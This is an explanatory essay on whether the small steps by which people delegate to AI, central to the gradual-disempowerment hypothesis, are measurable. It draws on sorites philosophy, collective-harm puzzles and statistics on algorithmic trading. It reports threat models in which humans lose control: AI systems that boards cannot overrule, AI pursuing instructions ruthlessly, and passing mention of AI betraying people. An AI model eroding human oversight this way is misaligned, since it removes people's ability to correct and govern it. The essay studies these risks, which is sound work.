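# Are the steps by which people delegate to AI too small to notice? The objection that they can be measured

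## What is the objection, and which argument does it answer?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers to AI systems, with no single takeover. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors named the idea in 2025, in a paper whose conference version is titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve a sudden loss of control, either because AI capabilities jump or because AI systems betray people in a coordinated way. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could lose their influence even if AI improved gradually and no system sought power, because machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, from worker and decision-maker to artist and companion.

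*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that competition could reduce people's influence by making institutions depend less on them. Economies and governments roughly serve human interests, partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. Where AI supplies the labour and thought, people lose some of that influence. AI may also win key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than a person would, which would weaken people's influence further. An institution that drifts away from human interests can also sway others, as rich companies have long swayed governments. People could eventually lose power for good, though 80,000 Hours is very unsure how likely any of this is.

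In this debate, delegation to AI means giving an AI system all or part of a task or decision that a person used to handle. An increment is one step in this process, such as one firm adopting a tool or one kind of decision passing from people to AI.

### Why the steps would be hard to notice

80,000 Hours describes delegation from the early adopters' perspective. A financial firm brings in AI trading systems that outcompete human traders, and politicians take on AI advisers that help them win elections. At this stage the adopters do well and lose no power, and their competitors copy them. The problems come later, when a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls because the AI systems had the better strategy, or when officials find they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them.

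Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call a similar process the erosion of control in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. In their account, AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, go on to supervise whole departments and end up running supply chains too large for any human to manage. People lose control without a coup, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

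Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the hypothesis to armed forces in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They expect military leaders who compare a human-run capability with a faster and perhaps cheaper AI system to conclude that the AI system should replace the humans. They warn that "subtle decreases in human control" may go unnoticed until people have already given up authority.

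Others describe a similar process. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to outsource decisions to ever smarter AI until deciding for themselves only brings worse results and so seems illogical. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes "passive loss of control", a category from the International AI Safety Report in which competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the image of a boiling frog for harms that build up slowly until society collapses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises her scenario alongside that of Kulveit and his co-authors.

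In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, though, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares "gradual" to "slow" in "slow takeoff" and says the process is gradual relative to the standard scenario of sudden takeover. A process can be gradual in that sense and still move in steps that everybody sees.

### The argument as a sorites

A sorites argument moves through many small steps, none of which seems to matter, to a conclusion that seems false. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap. In the ancient puzzle, adding one grain of wheat never seems to make a heap, so even a million grains do not make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) connects the puzzle with vague words such as "bald", "tall" and "old", which have no clear boundary. A small enough change never seems to decide whether such a word applies, a feature the philosopher Crispin Wright called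 tolerance.

With steps of delegation in place of grains, and "in control" as the vague phrase, the argument goes like this:

1. Before any delegation to AI, people are in control.
2. If people are in control after *n* steps of delegation, they are still in control after *n* + 1.
3. So people are in control after all the steps, however many there are.

Let C(*n*) stand for "people are in control after *n* steps" and let *N* be the total number of steps. The argument's premises are C(0) and "for every *n*, if C(*n*) then C(*n* + 1)", and its conclusion is C(*N*).

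People who fear gradual disempowerment do not believe the conclusion, but they fear that those who delegate to AI reason this way. At each step somebody checks, sees no change in how much control people have, and goes on. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an informal version of the puzzle, the "forced march", in which a speaker has to classify each case in turn and finds no point at which to change her answer. A society in her position would keep answering "still in control" well after the answer had become wrong.

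The argument depends on premise 2, the tolerance premise. The premise is plausible, since nobody can point to the adoption of one scheduling tool as the event that cost humanity its control. But an argument is a sorites only if its cases form a series along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, as the number of grains does for "heap". It is far from clear that the amount of delegation determines whether people are in control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Two countries could hand the same number of decisions to AI and differ greatly in how easily they could take them back.

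Control also comes at different levels and in varying degrees, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. So "in control" is vague in the way that "tall" is, and probably more so, because height is a single quantity and control is several things. This matters for both the sorites about delegation and the objection to it, because both focus on how much people have handed over.

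### The practical version

The same worry can be stated without the vague phrase. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives the example of a dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate will make to her weight. The dieter may know to the gram what the chocolate adds, and she is not confused about the word "overweight", but each time she finds that the difference is not worth giving up the chocolate for.

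For AI the reasoning would be:

1. Whoever faces a step of delegation gains something by taking it, such as time, money or an edge over rivals.
2. The control that people lose through that one step is too small to outweigh the gain.
3. So no step is one that it is reasonable to refuse.
4. Yet all the steps together cost people more control than the gains are worth.

The problem here is that 3 and 4 can both be true. Reasonable choices add up to a result that the people who made them would have rejected if someone had offered it to them all at once.

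Competition makes premise 2 easier to defend, for reasons that have little to do with the size of the steps. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind competitors who accept it. A firm that refuses preserves very little human control overall, because a rival takes the step anyway. The firm may therefore recognize that letting AI set all its prices is a large step and still take it. So an argument that starts from small steps can easily turn into an argument about the disadvantage of refusing, and the two arguments need different answers.

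The philosopher of law Hrafn Asgeirsson helps separate the sorites from the practical version. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, he argues that a slippery-slope argument that relies on a sorites in any robust sense is fundamentally flawed, because every workable response to the paradox rejects tolerance, rejects the logic or accepts the absurd conclusion. Respectable slippery-slope arguments get their force from empirical claims about what is likely to follow, so they are not really sorites arguments. He makes a related point about Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts one tiny rise in pain after another for money. The small-step principle there follows from the set-up of the case, so nobody can simply drop it.

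If that is right, whether the practical version succeeds depends on facts about AI adoption, such as how large the gains are, whether rivals would go ahead, and whether a firm or a ministry can reverse a step that turns out badly. A proof that "in control" has a sharp boundary somewhere would settle none of these questions.

### The objection as an argument of its own

Many kinds of delegation to AI can be measured. Exchanges, employers and software companies can publish share metrics, each giving the percentage of an activity that AI does, and people can track these from year to year. Someone who sees AI's share of trades, hiring decisions or code rising may well wonder in what sense the steps are too small to notice.

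This objection has no standard statement in the literature. Jedlička presses a neighbouring point: gradual scenarios assume that societies would not reflect on the changes under way, which he finds implausible on historical and sociological grounds. His complaint concerns conflict, public opinion and collective action, however, and he does not rest it on measurement. As a reconstruction, then, the objection has these parts:

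1. Steps of delegation show up in published figures, such as AI's share of some activity.
2. If steps show up in published figures, people can tell them apart.
3. The tolerance premise (a step never makes the difference between control and its loss) depends on people being unable to tell the steps apart.
4. So the tolerance premise is false, and the claim that no step looks like the one to refuse falls with it.

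Premises 1 and 2 are largely empirical, and whether they hold may differ between an exchange that logs every order and an employer that doesn't know how many managers paste applications into a chatbot. Premise 3 is a claim about how the sorites works, and it is the most open to challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition allows neighbouring cases to be "either indiscriminable or just slightly different", so the steps can be measurable, as when we count grains of wheat.

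The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. If the only reason to believe the tolerance premise were that nobody can tell one step from the next, good measurements would leave the premise unsupported, but they would not show that it is false.

The objector doesn't need measurements to show that premise 2 is false. Asgeirsson notes that most theorists of vagueness reject tolerance principles anyway, and in ordinary logic, if people are in control at the start and not at the end, there must be some step at which C(*n*) holds and C(*n* + 1) does not. Believers in gradual disempowerment accept this too, or at least have to accept that control is lost somewhere along the way. But they doubt that anyone will recognise the place in time to stop there. The objector therefore needs the stronger claim that the figures let people see where the premise fails, at least closely enough to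 act.

### Three senses of "imperceptible"

How well the objection works depends on what someone means by calling a step imperceptible. Suppose an AI system in a benefits office decides 40 of every 100 claims this month and 41 next month. The step from 40 to 41 could be imperceptible in three senses.

1. Undetectable: nobody can detect the step. The office keeps no log, say, or the monthly figure jumps about by more than one claim in a hundred anyway.
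2. Unfelt: those affected do not feel the step. The log shows the change, but claimants get the same sort of letter and the clerks have the same sort of day.
3. Negligible: people detect the step, and it seems to them too small to matter. The manager reads 41 in the monthly report and sees no reason to do anything about a difference of one.

Writers on gradual loss of control do not all have the same sense of "too small to notice" in mind. Fujimoto and Benz come closest to calling the steps undetectable, though they say only that the decreases might go undetected. Kasirzadeh's frog does not feel the water warming, and the early adopters in the 80,000 Hours story are even less likely to notice, because they feel they are succeeding. The small, sensible decisions in *Superintelligence Strategy* belong under "negligible", since somebody makes each of them knowingly and for a reason. Edgington's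 dieter is in the same situation.

A published share, if it is precise enough, refutes the claim that a step is undetectable. People who read and believe it can also learn of a step they do not feel. It adds nothing for the manager who already has the report. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that steps are undetectable, but few of these writers' arguments depend on that claim.

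Kulveit and his co-authors want these changes measured. The remedies that 80,000 Hours takes from their paper include metrics that track human and AI influence in economic, cultural and political systems, and plans for identifying warning signs. Fujimoto and Benz list the paper's research priorities as distinguishing AI that augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, finding the thresholds or tipping points past which that influence is critically weak, and measuring how well different interventions work. Someone who believes in the risk can accept every share that the objector cites and use it to look for the threshold.

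Fujimoto and Benz come a little closer to the objector's view. They suggest that methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects arrive. But they expect this to work only as the concept of disempowerment becomes clearer, and they think researchers still have to develop a formal framework that defines what to detect, even for military AI alone.

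## Does the argument need steps that nobody can detect?

Someone could count the grains in a pile of wheat and establish that it held 4,213 this morning and holds 4,212 now, but she would be no closer to knowing whether it is still a heap. According to the entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither conceptual analysis nor empirical inquiry can establish the minimum number of grains that a heap needs.

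The oldest sorites, the paradox of the heap, has countable steps, and counting them does not resolve it. People can tell when a single grain is removed and still accept tolerance. This counts against the premise the objector needs most, that people accept tolerance only because they cannot tell one step from the next. The premise might still be true of other words, possibly including "in control".

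### Where tolerance comes from

Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, defined tolerance for a word F and a dimension φ along which enough change always turns something that is F into something that is not. Size is such a dimension for "heap", and maturity is one for "child". F is tolerant with respect to φ if some positive amount of change along φ is never enough to affect whether F justly applies.

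This definition does not require the change to go unnoticed. One of Wright's examples is a row of colour patches running from red to orange, in which a viewer can only just distinguish each patch from the next. She sees each difference in shade, but it seems too small to be a difference in colour, so she keeps calling the patches red until she has called an orange one red.

Wright asks what would follow if speakers could discover the rules for their words by reflecting on how they teach and use them. He concludes that the rules would contradict one another, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that view, not to accept that orange patches are red. He also finds several sources of tolerance.

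People use "heap" for rough judgements by eye. He remarks that it would be absurd if whether someone had obeyed an order to pour out a heap of sand depended on a count of the grains. "Child" is tolerant because of what people use it for. Nobody passes from childhood to adolescence between one heartbeat and the next, although a doctor could count the heartbeats. People expect a basic moral sense from a child but not from an infant, and they demand things of adults that they don't demand of adolescents. It would be irrational and unfair to make such large differences in rights and duties depend on one heartbeat.

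"Red" has a further source of tolerance, because looks alone settle whether it applies. Wright describes a second row of patches, in which each patch looks exactly like its neighbours although the two ends look different. This is possible because matching is not transitive. A can match B and B can match C even though A does not match C. If a patch is red and another looks just like it, the other must be red too, and so on down the row. Here tolerance depends on people's inability to tell neighbours apart, as the objector supposes it always does.

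Even in this case an instrument would not help much. A spectrometer might distinguish two patches that no eye can, but they would still look the same, and how a thing looks is what justifies calling it red. Someone who let the spectrometer decide would no longer be using "red" in its ordinary sense.

Many vague words do not depend on how things look. A bank can state a customer's wealth to the penny, yet no single penny makes her rich. "In control" seems to belong with "rich" and "child" rather than with "red". A minister can feel fully in charge of a benefits system that she could no longer change if she tried. Two ministries could seem identical to a minister when only one of them can overrule its AI systems. Neither would be possible if control were a matter of how things seem. "Feels in control" does behave like "red", since a step that changes nothing the minister notices cannot change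 how she feels.

"In control" is also like "child" in that much follows from applying it. When people are in control, others hold them responsible for what happens and ask them to explain it or put it right. It would look arbitrary to hold a ministry responsible for its decisions when AI makes 40% of them and to excuse it at 41%. This tolerance of small changes comes from what people use the phrase for, so measuring the percentage more exactly would not remove it. People can still fix a line by decree, as they do with the voting age, though Wright thinks they do so with "a sense of artificiality and absurdity".

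He also considers a rival account, on which vague words are merely unfinished. Two neighbouring countries may have agreed to have a border between them without agreeing where it lies. Someone walking from one to the other can't conclude that each further pace keeps her in the first country, and likewise the tolerance premise is false on this account. But even a surveyor who measured every pace to the millimetre would not find the border, because the two governments have not yet drawn it.

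### A dial that anyone can read

The practical version of the argument, in which each step is worth taking but taking them all is not, also has a classic case with numbered steps. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined someone who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week she may turn it up by one setting, which earns her $10,000, but she can never turn it back down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are agony.

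At each setting, she seems to have what Quinn calls a "clear and repeatable reason" to go on, since she gets money for a difference she cannot feel. If she acts on that reason a thousand times, she ends with $10 million and a life of unbearable pain, which is far worse than having stayed at zero.

The self-torturer has a dial in front of him with a number for every step. According to *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a restatement on a philosophy blog, he can also compare the settings once a week, so he knows what lies ahead. He is still in trouble, even though few people who delegate work to AI will ever have such good information. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) reproduces Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another". Quinn's examples include one more bite of food and one more puff of smoke, even though anybody can count the cigarettes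 left in a packet.

The puzzle does not need steps that nobody can feel. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, points out that it arises just as well if each setting hurts slightly but noticeably more than the last, because a person might reasonably accept a slight increase in pain for $10,000. He also describes somebody who wants to stay up as late as she can while still getting a restful night's sleep. One more minute never seems to make the difference between a restful night and a bad one, so she stays up for it. If she keeps thinking this way, she will be awake at dawn, even if she can see each minute pass on a clock by the bed.

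Elson's own solution is useful because it brings out what she, or the self-torturer, would need to know. He treats the case as a sorites on a comparison: is this extra pain worth this extra money? To show the structure he first makes the case precise. The money is worth 5 units per setting. The disutility of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. His functions give these values around the turning point, rounded to one decimal place:

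| Dial setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The tenth turn brings a gain of 5 units and a loss of about 4.3, so it is worth taking. The eleventh brings a gain of 5 and a loss of about 5.8, so the self-torturer should stop at 10, even though both turns move the dial by the same amount.

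In the real case her preferences are vague, so the peak is spread over a range of settings. Elson argues that she does well enough if she stops anywhere in that range. The belief that every turn is worth taking is then a tolerance principle like the one about grains, and like that one it is false for at least one step.

Elson's solution gives the objector some support. It works for steps that the self-torturer can feel, and he admits that an imperceptible increase would be harder to deal with. If she feels no worse after a turn, it is hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000. So it can matter a great deal whether people perceive the steps, but they have to perceive the pain itself. If the self-torturer can read each increase on the dial but can't feel it, she still faces Quinn's puzzle.

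Elson is replying to Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who think that a vague project, such as living a life free of pain, permits the self-torturer to stop at some point even if the next turn would earn her money. Their view would suit a government that wants to remain in charge but cannot say which delegated task would end its control. It could turn down a profitable step for the sake of that project without showing that the step itself would do any damage. This permission does not depend on how well the government can count its steps.

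A person who decides in advance to stop at 10 needs the dial to know when they have reached it. Metrics for the share delegated to AI could help in the same way, provided that somebody chooses a limit and keeps to it.

### A thousand torturers

The self-torturer is one person making a series of choices. Delegation to AI also involves many firms and offices choosing at once, each with a small effect on everyone else. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy discuss Quinn's puzzle together with such group cases in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997). The best-known group case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

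Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns one victim's dial all the way up. Later, each presses a button that turns every victim's dial up by a single notch. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, so each torturer can claim to have done no harm.

As with Quinn's dial, an observer could measure every step. An ammeter would register each press of a button, and the torturers could publish the running total. The case is hard because the victim feels no difference, so no single press seems to do anything bad. *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms* uses the name "ex nihilo" for the underlying claim that a series of changes can make a situation worse even though none of them alters its value at all.

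Parfit thought that people who excuse the torturers make a mistake in "moral mathematics" by assuming that imperceptible effects on others cannot make an act wrong. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that Parfit's account is less simple than he claims, and that probabilistic risk assessment deals better with supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that cases like this can exist. His version has one victim and a thousand switches, each in the hands of a different person. With 777 switches on, the victim is in considerable pain, and supposedly he can't tell when somebody flips the 778th. Kagan's argument goes as follows:

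1. With no switches on, the victim answers "no" when someone asks whether he is in pain.
2. Suppose that no state ever feels different from the one before it. Then he must give the same answer in each state as in the one before.
3. So he answers "no" with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand.
4. But with a thousand switches on he is in agony and answers "yes".

The supposition in 2 must therefore be false, and at least one switch makes a difference that the victim can perceive. The difference can be small. Kagan expects the victim's answers to grow gradually more hesitant, so that a switch perhaps raises his reports of mild discomfort from ten times in a hundred to eleven. The victim might even miss the difference when he compares two neighbouring states directly, and notice it only by comparing each with a third. For example, state 66 may feel the same as state 0 while state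 67 does not.

If some switches make a difference, each torturer runs a risk of flipping one of them. Kagan explains such risks with the example of a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know how many people will buy today has one chance in 25 of causing an order for 25 more birds, so on average her purchase causes one chicken's suffering. More generally, suppose that *n* people act, together gain *g* in equal shares, and one of the acts sets off a harm of size *B*. The expected value of each act is *g*/*n* − *B*/*n*, which is negative whenever the harm is larger than the gain. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this appeal to expected consequences, which he also finds in Parfit and others.

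Accurate figures may not help the objector, because they can remove a person's reason to refrain. Suppose Kagan's customer learns that orders go out at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Her purchase will be the 67th, so it changes nothing, and Kagan accepts that he can no longer condemn it on these grounds. If 74 others were buying, she would have a strong reason to refrain, because her purchase would trigger an order.

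Kagan imagines a light above the counter that turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. To get such a warning, a shopper would need both the count of purchases and the threshold for an order. A firm that knows AI's share of the decisions in its industry has the count but not the threshold, so the published share does not change its risk of taking the decisive step. If someone discovered the threshold, every firm safely below it could go ahead with a clear conscience.

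### Does some step have to be noticeable?

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same journal with *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). Spiekermann (*Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, 2014) thinks Nefsky showed that Kagan too quickly dismisses sorites-like situations in which no further act adds to the harm that anyone perceives.

The second step of Kagan's argument is its weak point, because it assumes that if two neighbouring states feel alike, the victim must describe them alike. Wright's second row of patches makes this doubtful. A viewer who walks along it has to stop saying "red" somewhere, and wherever she stops, the patch in front of her looks exactly like the one she has just called red. A torture victim might likewise give different descriptions of two states that feel the same.

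Kagan can respond by comparing with a third state, but Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, finds both lines of defence problematic. One requires the relation "cannot perceive the difference between" to be transitive, which is controversial. The other requires a suitable third state to always be available.

Gunnemyr agrees only partly with Nefsky. He thinks she exposes serious shortcomings in the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong, and he argues that the leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. But the threshold need not be perceptible, so if only perceptible differences matter morally, someone can cross it without causing any morally relevant harm.

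Nefsky draws a different lesson in her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*. She argues, against a common assumption, that an act can help to cause a harm even if the harm would have been no smaller without it, and that this can give a person a reason not to do it. If she is right, a company could have a reason not to delegate a decision to AI even if no study, however sensitive, would find that its step had reduced anybody's influence.

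The objector would presumably like Kagan to win this dispute, since he argues that somebody can notice at least one step. But Kagan says his argument doesn't answer the sorites. People who find the heap puzzling need to claim only that one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. They don't need to claim that adding a grain never makes a visible difference, and Kagan thinks they shouldn't. His result therefore doesn't affect the tolerance of "in control". Somebody may notice when a ministry's staff first hesitate before overruling the software and still think, with some justification, that one hesitation is not the loss of control.

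### Measuring the dose and measuring the harm

Flipping a switch on Kagan's machine always increases the current, by an amount that an engineer could state exactly. It may or may not increase the victim's pain, which is what matters. Kagan finds it hard to believe that a little more current, or slightly faster firing of the victim's neurons, could be a harm in itself.

The current is the dose and the pain is the harm. In the case of AI, the dose is how much people have delegated and the harm is how much influence they have lost. The share of trades or hiring decisions delegated to AI measures the dose, as the position of the dial does. The objector concludes from a rise in this share that the steps towards disempowerment are visible, but she has shown only that the dose is increasing.

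This might not matter much with the torture machine, because the current determines the pain, and anyone who knew the curve relating them could convert one into the other. Nobody has such a curve for delegation, and there may not be one. Take the benefits office again, where AI decides 41 of every 100 claims. Suppose the figure stays at 41 for a year, during which the last clerk who can work through a claim by hand retires. The office has lost the ability to take the work back, even though the share hasn't changed. In another year the figure might jump to 60 because the office has let the system handle changes of address, with no loss that anyone would mind. Whether control does fall as the share rises is an empirical question, and the share alone can't settle it.

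Influence also differs from pain in a way that both helps and hurts the objector. Pain is a matter of how someone feels, which is why Kagan can make no sense of an imperceptible increase in it. He allows that other parts of a good life may come in amounts too small to perceive, and influence over one's government looks like one of them. A citizen could lose a little of it without feeling anything, and the loss could still be real. The large loss at the end is then the sum of small ones. People who worry about gradual disempowerment can therefore say that a single step is slightly bad more easily than Parfit's critics can say it about a single notch on a dial.

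But Kagan's assurance that somebody will eventually notice no longer holds either. His argument needs a victim who says "no" at the beginning and "yes" at the end, and people who have lost their influence might never say "yes". The early adopters whom 80,000 Hours describes are winning elections and beating their competitors, and a minister whose AI systems run everything smoothly may report that she is in control at every stage, including the last. If the answer never changes, asking people how they feel would not reveal the harm at any step.

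Somebody would have to measure it in another way. For the benefits office, this might mean recording how often officials who try to change the system's decisions succeed, or testing each year whether the staff could run the office for a week without the system. These are proxies, and a sceptic could dispute either, but at least they concern what people can still do.

Old records would matter more here than frequent ones. Wright notes that people learn basic colour words from examples and have to rely on memory when they use them, so a change too slight to remember can't affect whether such a word applies. Officials who judge their own control from memory will miss slow change for a similar reason. The self-torturer can try out other settings before she decides, but a ministry can't return to the conditions of ten years ago. If someone recorded what its staff could do then, it can compare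 that with what they can do now. The same kind of comparison might show Kagan's victim the difference between states 66 and 67.

### Undetectable, negligible, unfelt

A reliable log disproves the claim that nobody could detect a step from 40 claims in a hundred to 41. It also weakens Fujimoto and Benz's warning that decreases in human control may go unnoticed, but only if the log records decreases of that kind.

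Measuring each step doesn't refute the view that it is negligible, because the manager who holds that view has already seen the figure. She may even find it reassuring, since one claim in a hundred sounds like very little. To persuade her to stop, someone would have to give her a different kind of reason, such as an agreed limit, a threshold she is about to cross, or evidence that the gains no longer cover the losses.

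When the people affected can't feel the steps, whether measurement helps them depends on what the log records. Claimants can learn from a published share that more of their cases go to a machine, but not whether they can still appeal to someone with the power to change the result. Losing that appeal is the loss they would not otherwise feel. They could learn more from a record of successful appeals. It would also give the manager something like the pain column in Elson's table. She might still think each month's fall in successful appeals too small to act on, but she could see whether the falls were getting larger and compare them with what the office was saving.

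## How is AI's share of trades and hiring decisions counted?

The objector's first premise is that steps of delegation show up in published figures. Anyone who produces such a figure has to make three choices first, and each can change the result even if the amount of delegation stays the same:

1. The unit is the thing they count. An exchange can count trades, the money that changes hands or the orders that traders send.
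2. The attribution rule determines when a unit counts as the work of AI.
3. The denominator is the total they divide by, such as all trades in a country or only the trades of firms that answered a survey.

At the benefits office where AI decides 41 of every 100 claims, AI's share of the money could be 10% if it mostly handles small claims. If a clerk approves the system's recommendations with one click, the office needs a rule for whether the clerk or the system made the decision. It also has to settle whether the 100 includes claims that people withdrew before anyone looked at them.

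The general form of a share metric is

S = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where both sums cover every case *i* in the denominator. The attribution rule sets aᵢ to 1 if AI did the case and to 0 if it did not. The weight wᵢ depends on the unit: it is 1 for every case when the office counts claims, and the value of the claim when it counts money. The weights can matter a lot. If a fund manager buys €900,000 of shares in one trade and an algorithm makes ten trades of €10,000 each, the algorithm has made 91% of the trades and 10% of the value traded.

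### Algorithmic, high-frequency and AI-driven trading

Exchanges log every order, which seems to support the objection, but much of what regulators publish concerns algorithmic trading, which need not involve AI. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or for what quantity, with little or no human intervention. A program that splits a pension fund's purchase into 500 equal pieces and buys one every minute fits this definition, even though it doesn't learn or predict anything.

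High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading at great speed. To count as high-frequency under MiFID II, trading must involve infrastructure that cuts delays (for example, computers next to the exchange's), a system that places orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages during the day. AI-driven trading, in the sense that matters for delegation to AI, uses a model that has learned from data. Such a model can trade slowly, and a high-frequency algorithm can follow fixed rules that a person wrote.

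The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, put algorithmic trades at about 75% of transactions on Dutch trading venues, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes Market Watch on algorithmic trading* (2023). The AFM distinguishes execution algorithms, which carry out an order after someone else has decided to trade, from trading algorithms, which can make that decision. Handing over the decision to trade is a much larger step than handing over the timing of an order, but both count as algorithmic trading under MiFID II.

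The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) interprets the definition of algorithmic trading broadly. Hogan Lovells' *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that, in a February 2026 briefing for supervisors, ESMA explained that trading is algorithmic if an algorithm sets any single parameter of the order, even where humans intervene. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, says ESMA now considers professional trading without algorithms to be the exception. A share that is already close to its maximum can't rise much as people delegate more. A firm that lets an algorithm choose the minute of purchase already counts, so the share won't change if the firm later lets the algorithm choose what to buy.

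### One month of trades under two rules

ESMA researchers showed how much the attribution rule matters. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) studied about 10.5 million trades in 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. They used two methods to identify high-frequency trading because no available method captured it exactly.

One estimate used a list of firms whose main business was high-frequency trading. The list was compiled from company websites, newspaper articles and industry events, sometimes checked with supervisors, and included 20 of 394 groups. The estimate counted all of those 20 groups' trades and nobody else's.

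For the other estimate they looked at how quickly traders changed or cancelled their orders. If the fastest 10% of a group's changes and cancellations in a stock took less than 100 milliseconds, all of its trading in that stock counted. They then tried other cut-offs. The results, in per cent, were:

| Unit | List of firms | Order speed, 50 ms | Order speed, 100 ms | Order speed, 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
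| Value traded | 24 | 37 | 43 | 60 |
| Number of trades | 30 | 44 | 49 | 64 |
| Number of orders | 58 | 72 | 76 | 84 |

The share of high-frequency trading in the same stocks in the same month ranged from 24% to 84%, depending on how it was counted. The figures rise down each column because high-frequency traders make smaller trades than others and send more orders for each trade.

Bouveret and colleagues treat 24% of value traded as a lower bound, because the list leaves out investment banks that also trade at high frequency. They think 43% is probably an upper bound, because it includes a bank's slower trades for clients if the bank also trades fast in the same stock. Of the 43%, 19 points come from the listed firms, 22 from investment banks and 2 from others. Both rules count only 19% of the value traded as high-frequency, while 48% counts under at least one of them. On the Milan exchange,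 the estimate meant as a lower bound was the higher one, at 25% against 20%.

The choice of counting rule can even determine whether high-frequency trading appears to rise or fall. Germany's law on high-frequency trading came into force on 15 May 2013, in the middle of the sample. On Deutsche Börse, high-frequency trading then fell from 23% to 19% of value traded when counted by the list of firms, but rose from 34% to 36% when counted by order speed. Bouveret and colleagues saw no clear pattern, and the sample covers only about two weeks on each side of the law's start.

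A further complication is that the study used neither of the two definitions ESMA had proposed for use in EU law, as *Slave to a label?*, a blog post on Finextra, points out. All these figures describe the speed of trading in 2013, so they don't measure AI's share today. They are still a warning to the objector, and they come from a field with unusually detailed records.

The share of trading done by algorithms also depends on how trades are counted, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If algorithms do half of the buying and half of the selling, and are matched with people and each other at random, then 25% of trades have people on both sides, 25% have algorithms on both sides, and 50% have one of each. One can correctly put the algorithms' share at 50% by counting sides of trades, 75% by counting trades with any algorithm, or 25% by counting trades with no person.

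### What newer figures count

Regulators now ask firms directly about AI, but they mostly count firms and uses. In ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), firms surveyed in the third quarter of 2025 reported 836 AI use cases. Only 10 concerned algorithmic trading and 3 high-frequency trading. Firms classed 5% of all use cases as highly autonomous, and nearly half were still in development or experimental.

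The AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* covers four large Dutch firms that trade with their own money. At these firms, by contrast, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments such as futures and shares rely on machine learning to continuously predict an instrument's value.

ESMA's and the AFM's findings could both be right, because they counted different things in different firms. ESMA counted use cases, so a chatbot that helps ten employees counts the same as a model that sends orders all day. A third of its respondents had ten or fewer staff. The survey was also voluntary and, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*, not necessarily representative of EU securities firms. The AFM looked at algorithms in the firms where one would expect to find the most machine learning.

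We can't multiply the Dutch figures, 75% of trades made by algorithms and at least 80% of algorithms using machine learning, to conclude that AI is behind at least 60% of Dutch trades. The 80% is a share of algorithms, and a few simple algorithms might make most of the trades. It also comes from four firms in the Netherlands, while firms from other countries carry out most of the algorithmic trades on Dutch venues.

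British figures raise similar problems. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the 196 respondents use AI, up from 75% in 2024, and 2% have deployed agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% use or plan to use agents for tasks such as executing trades.

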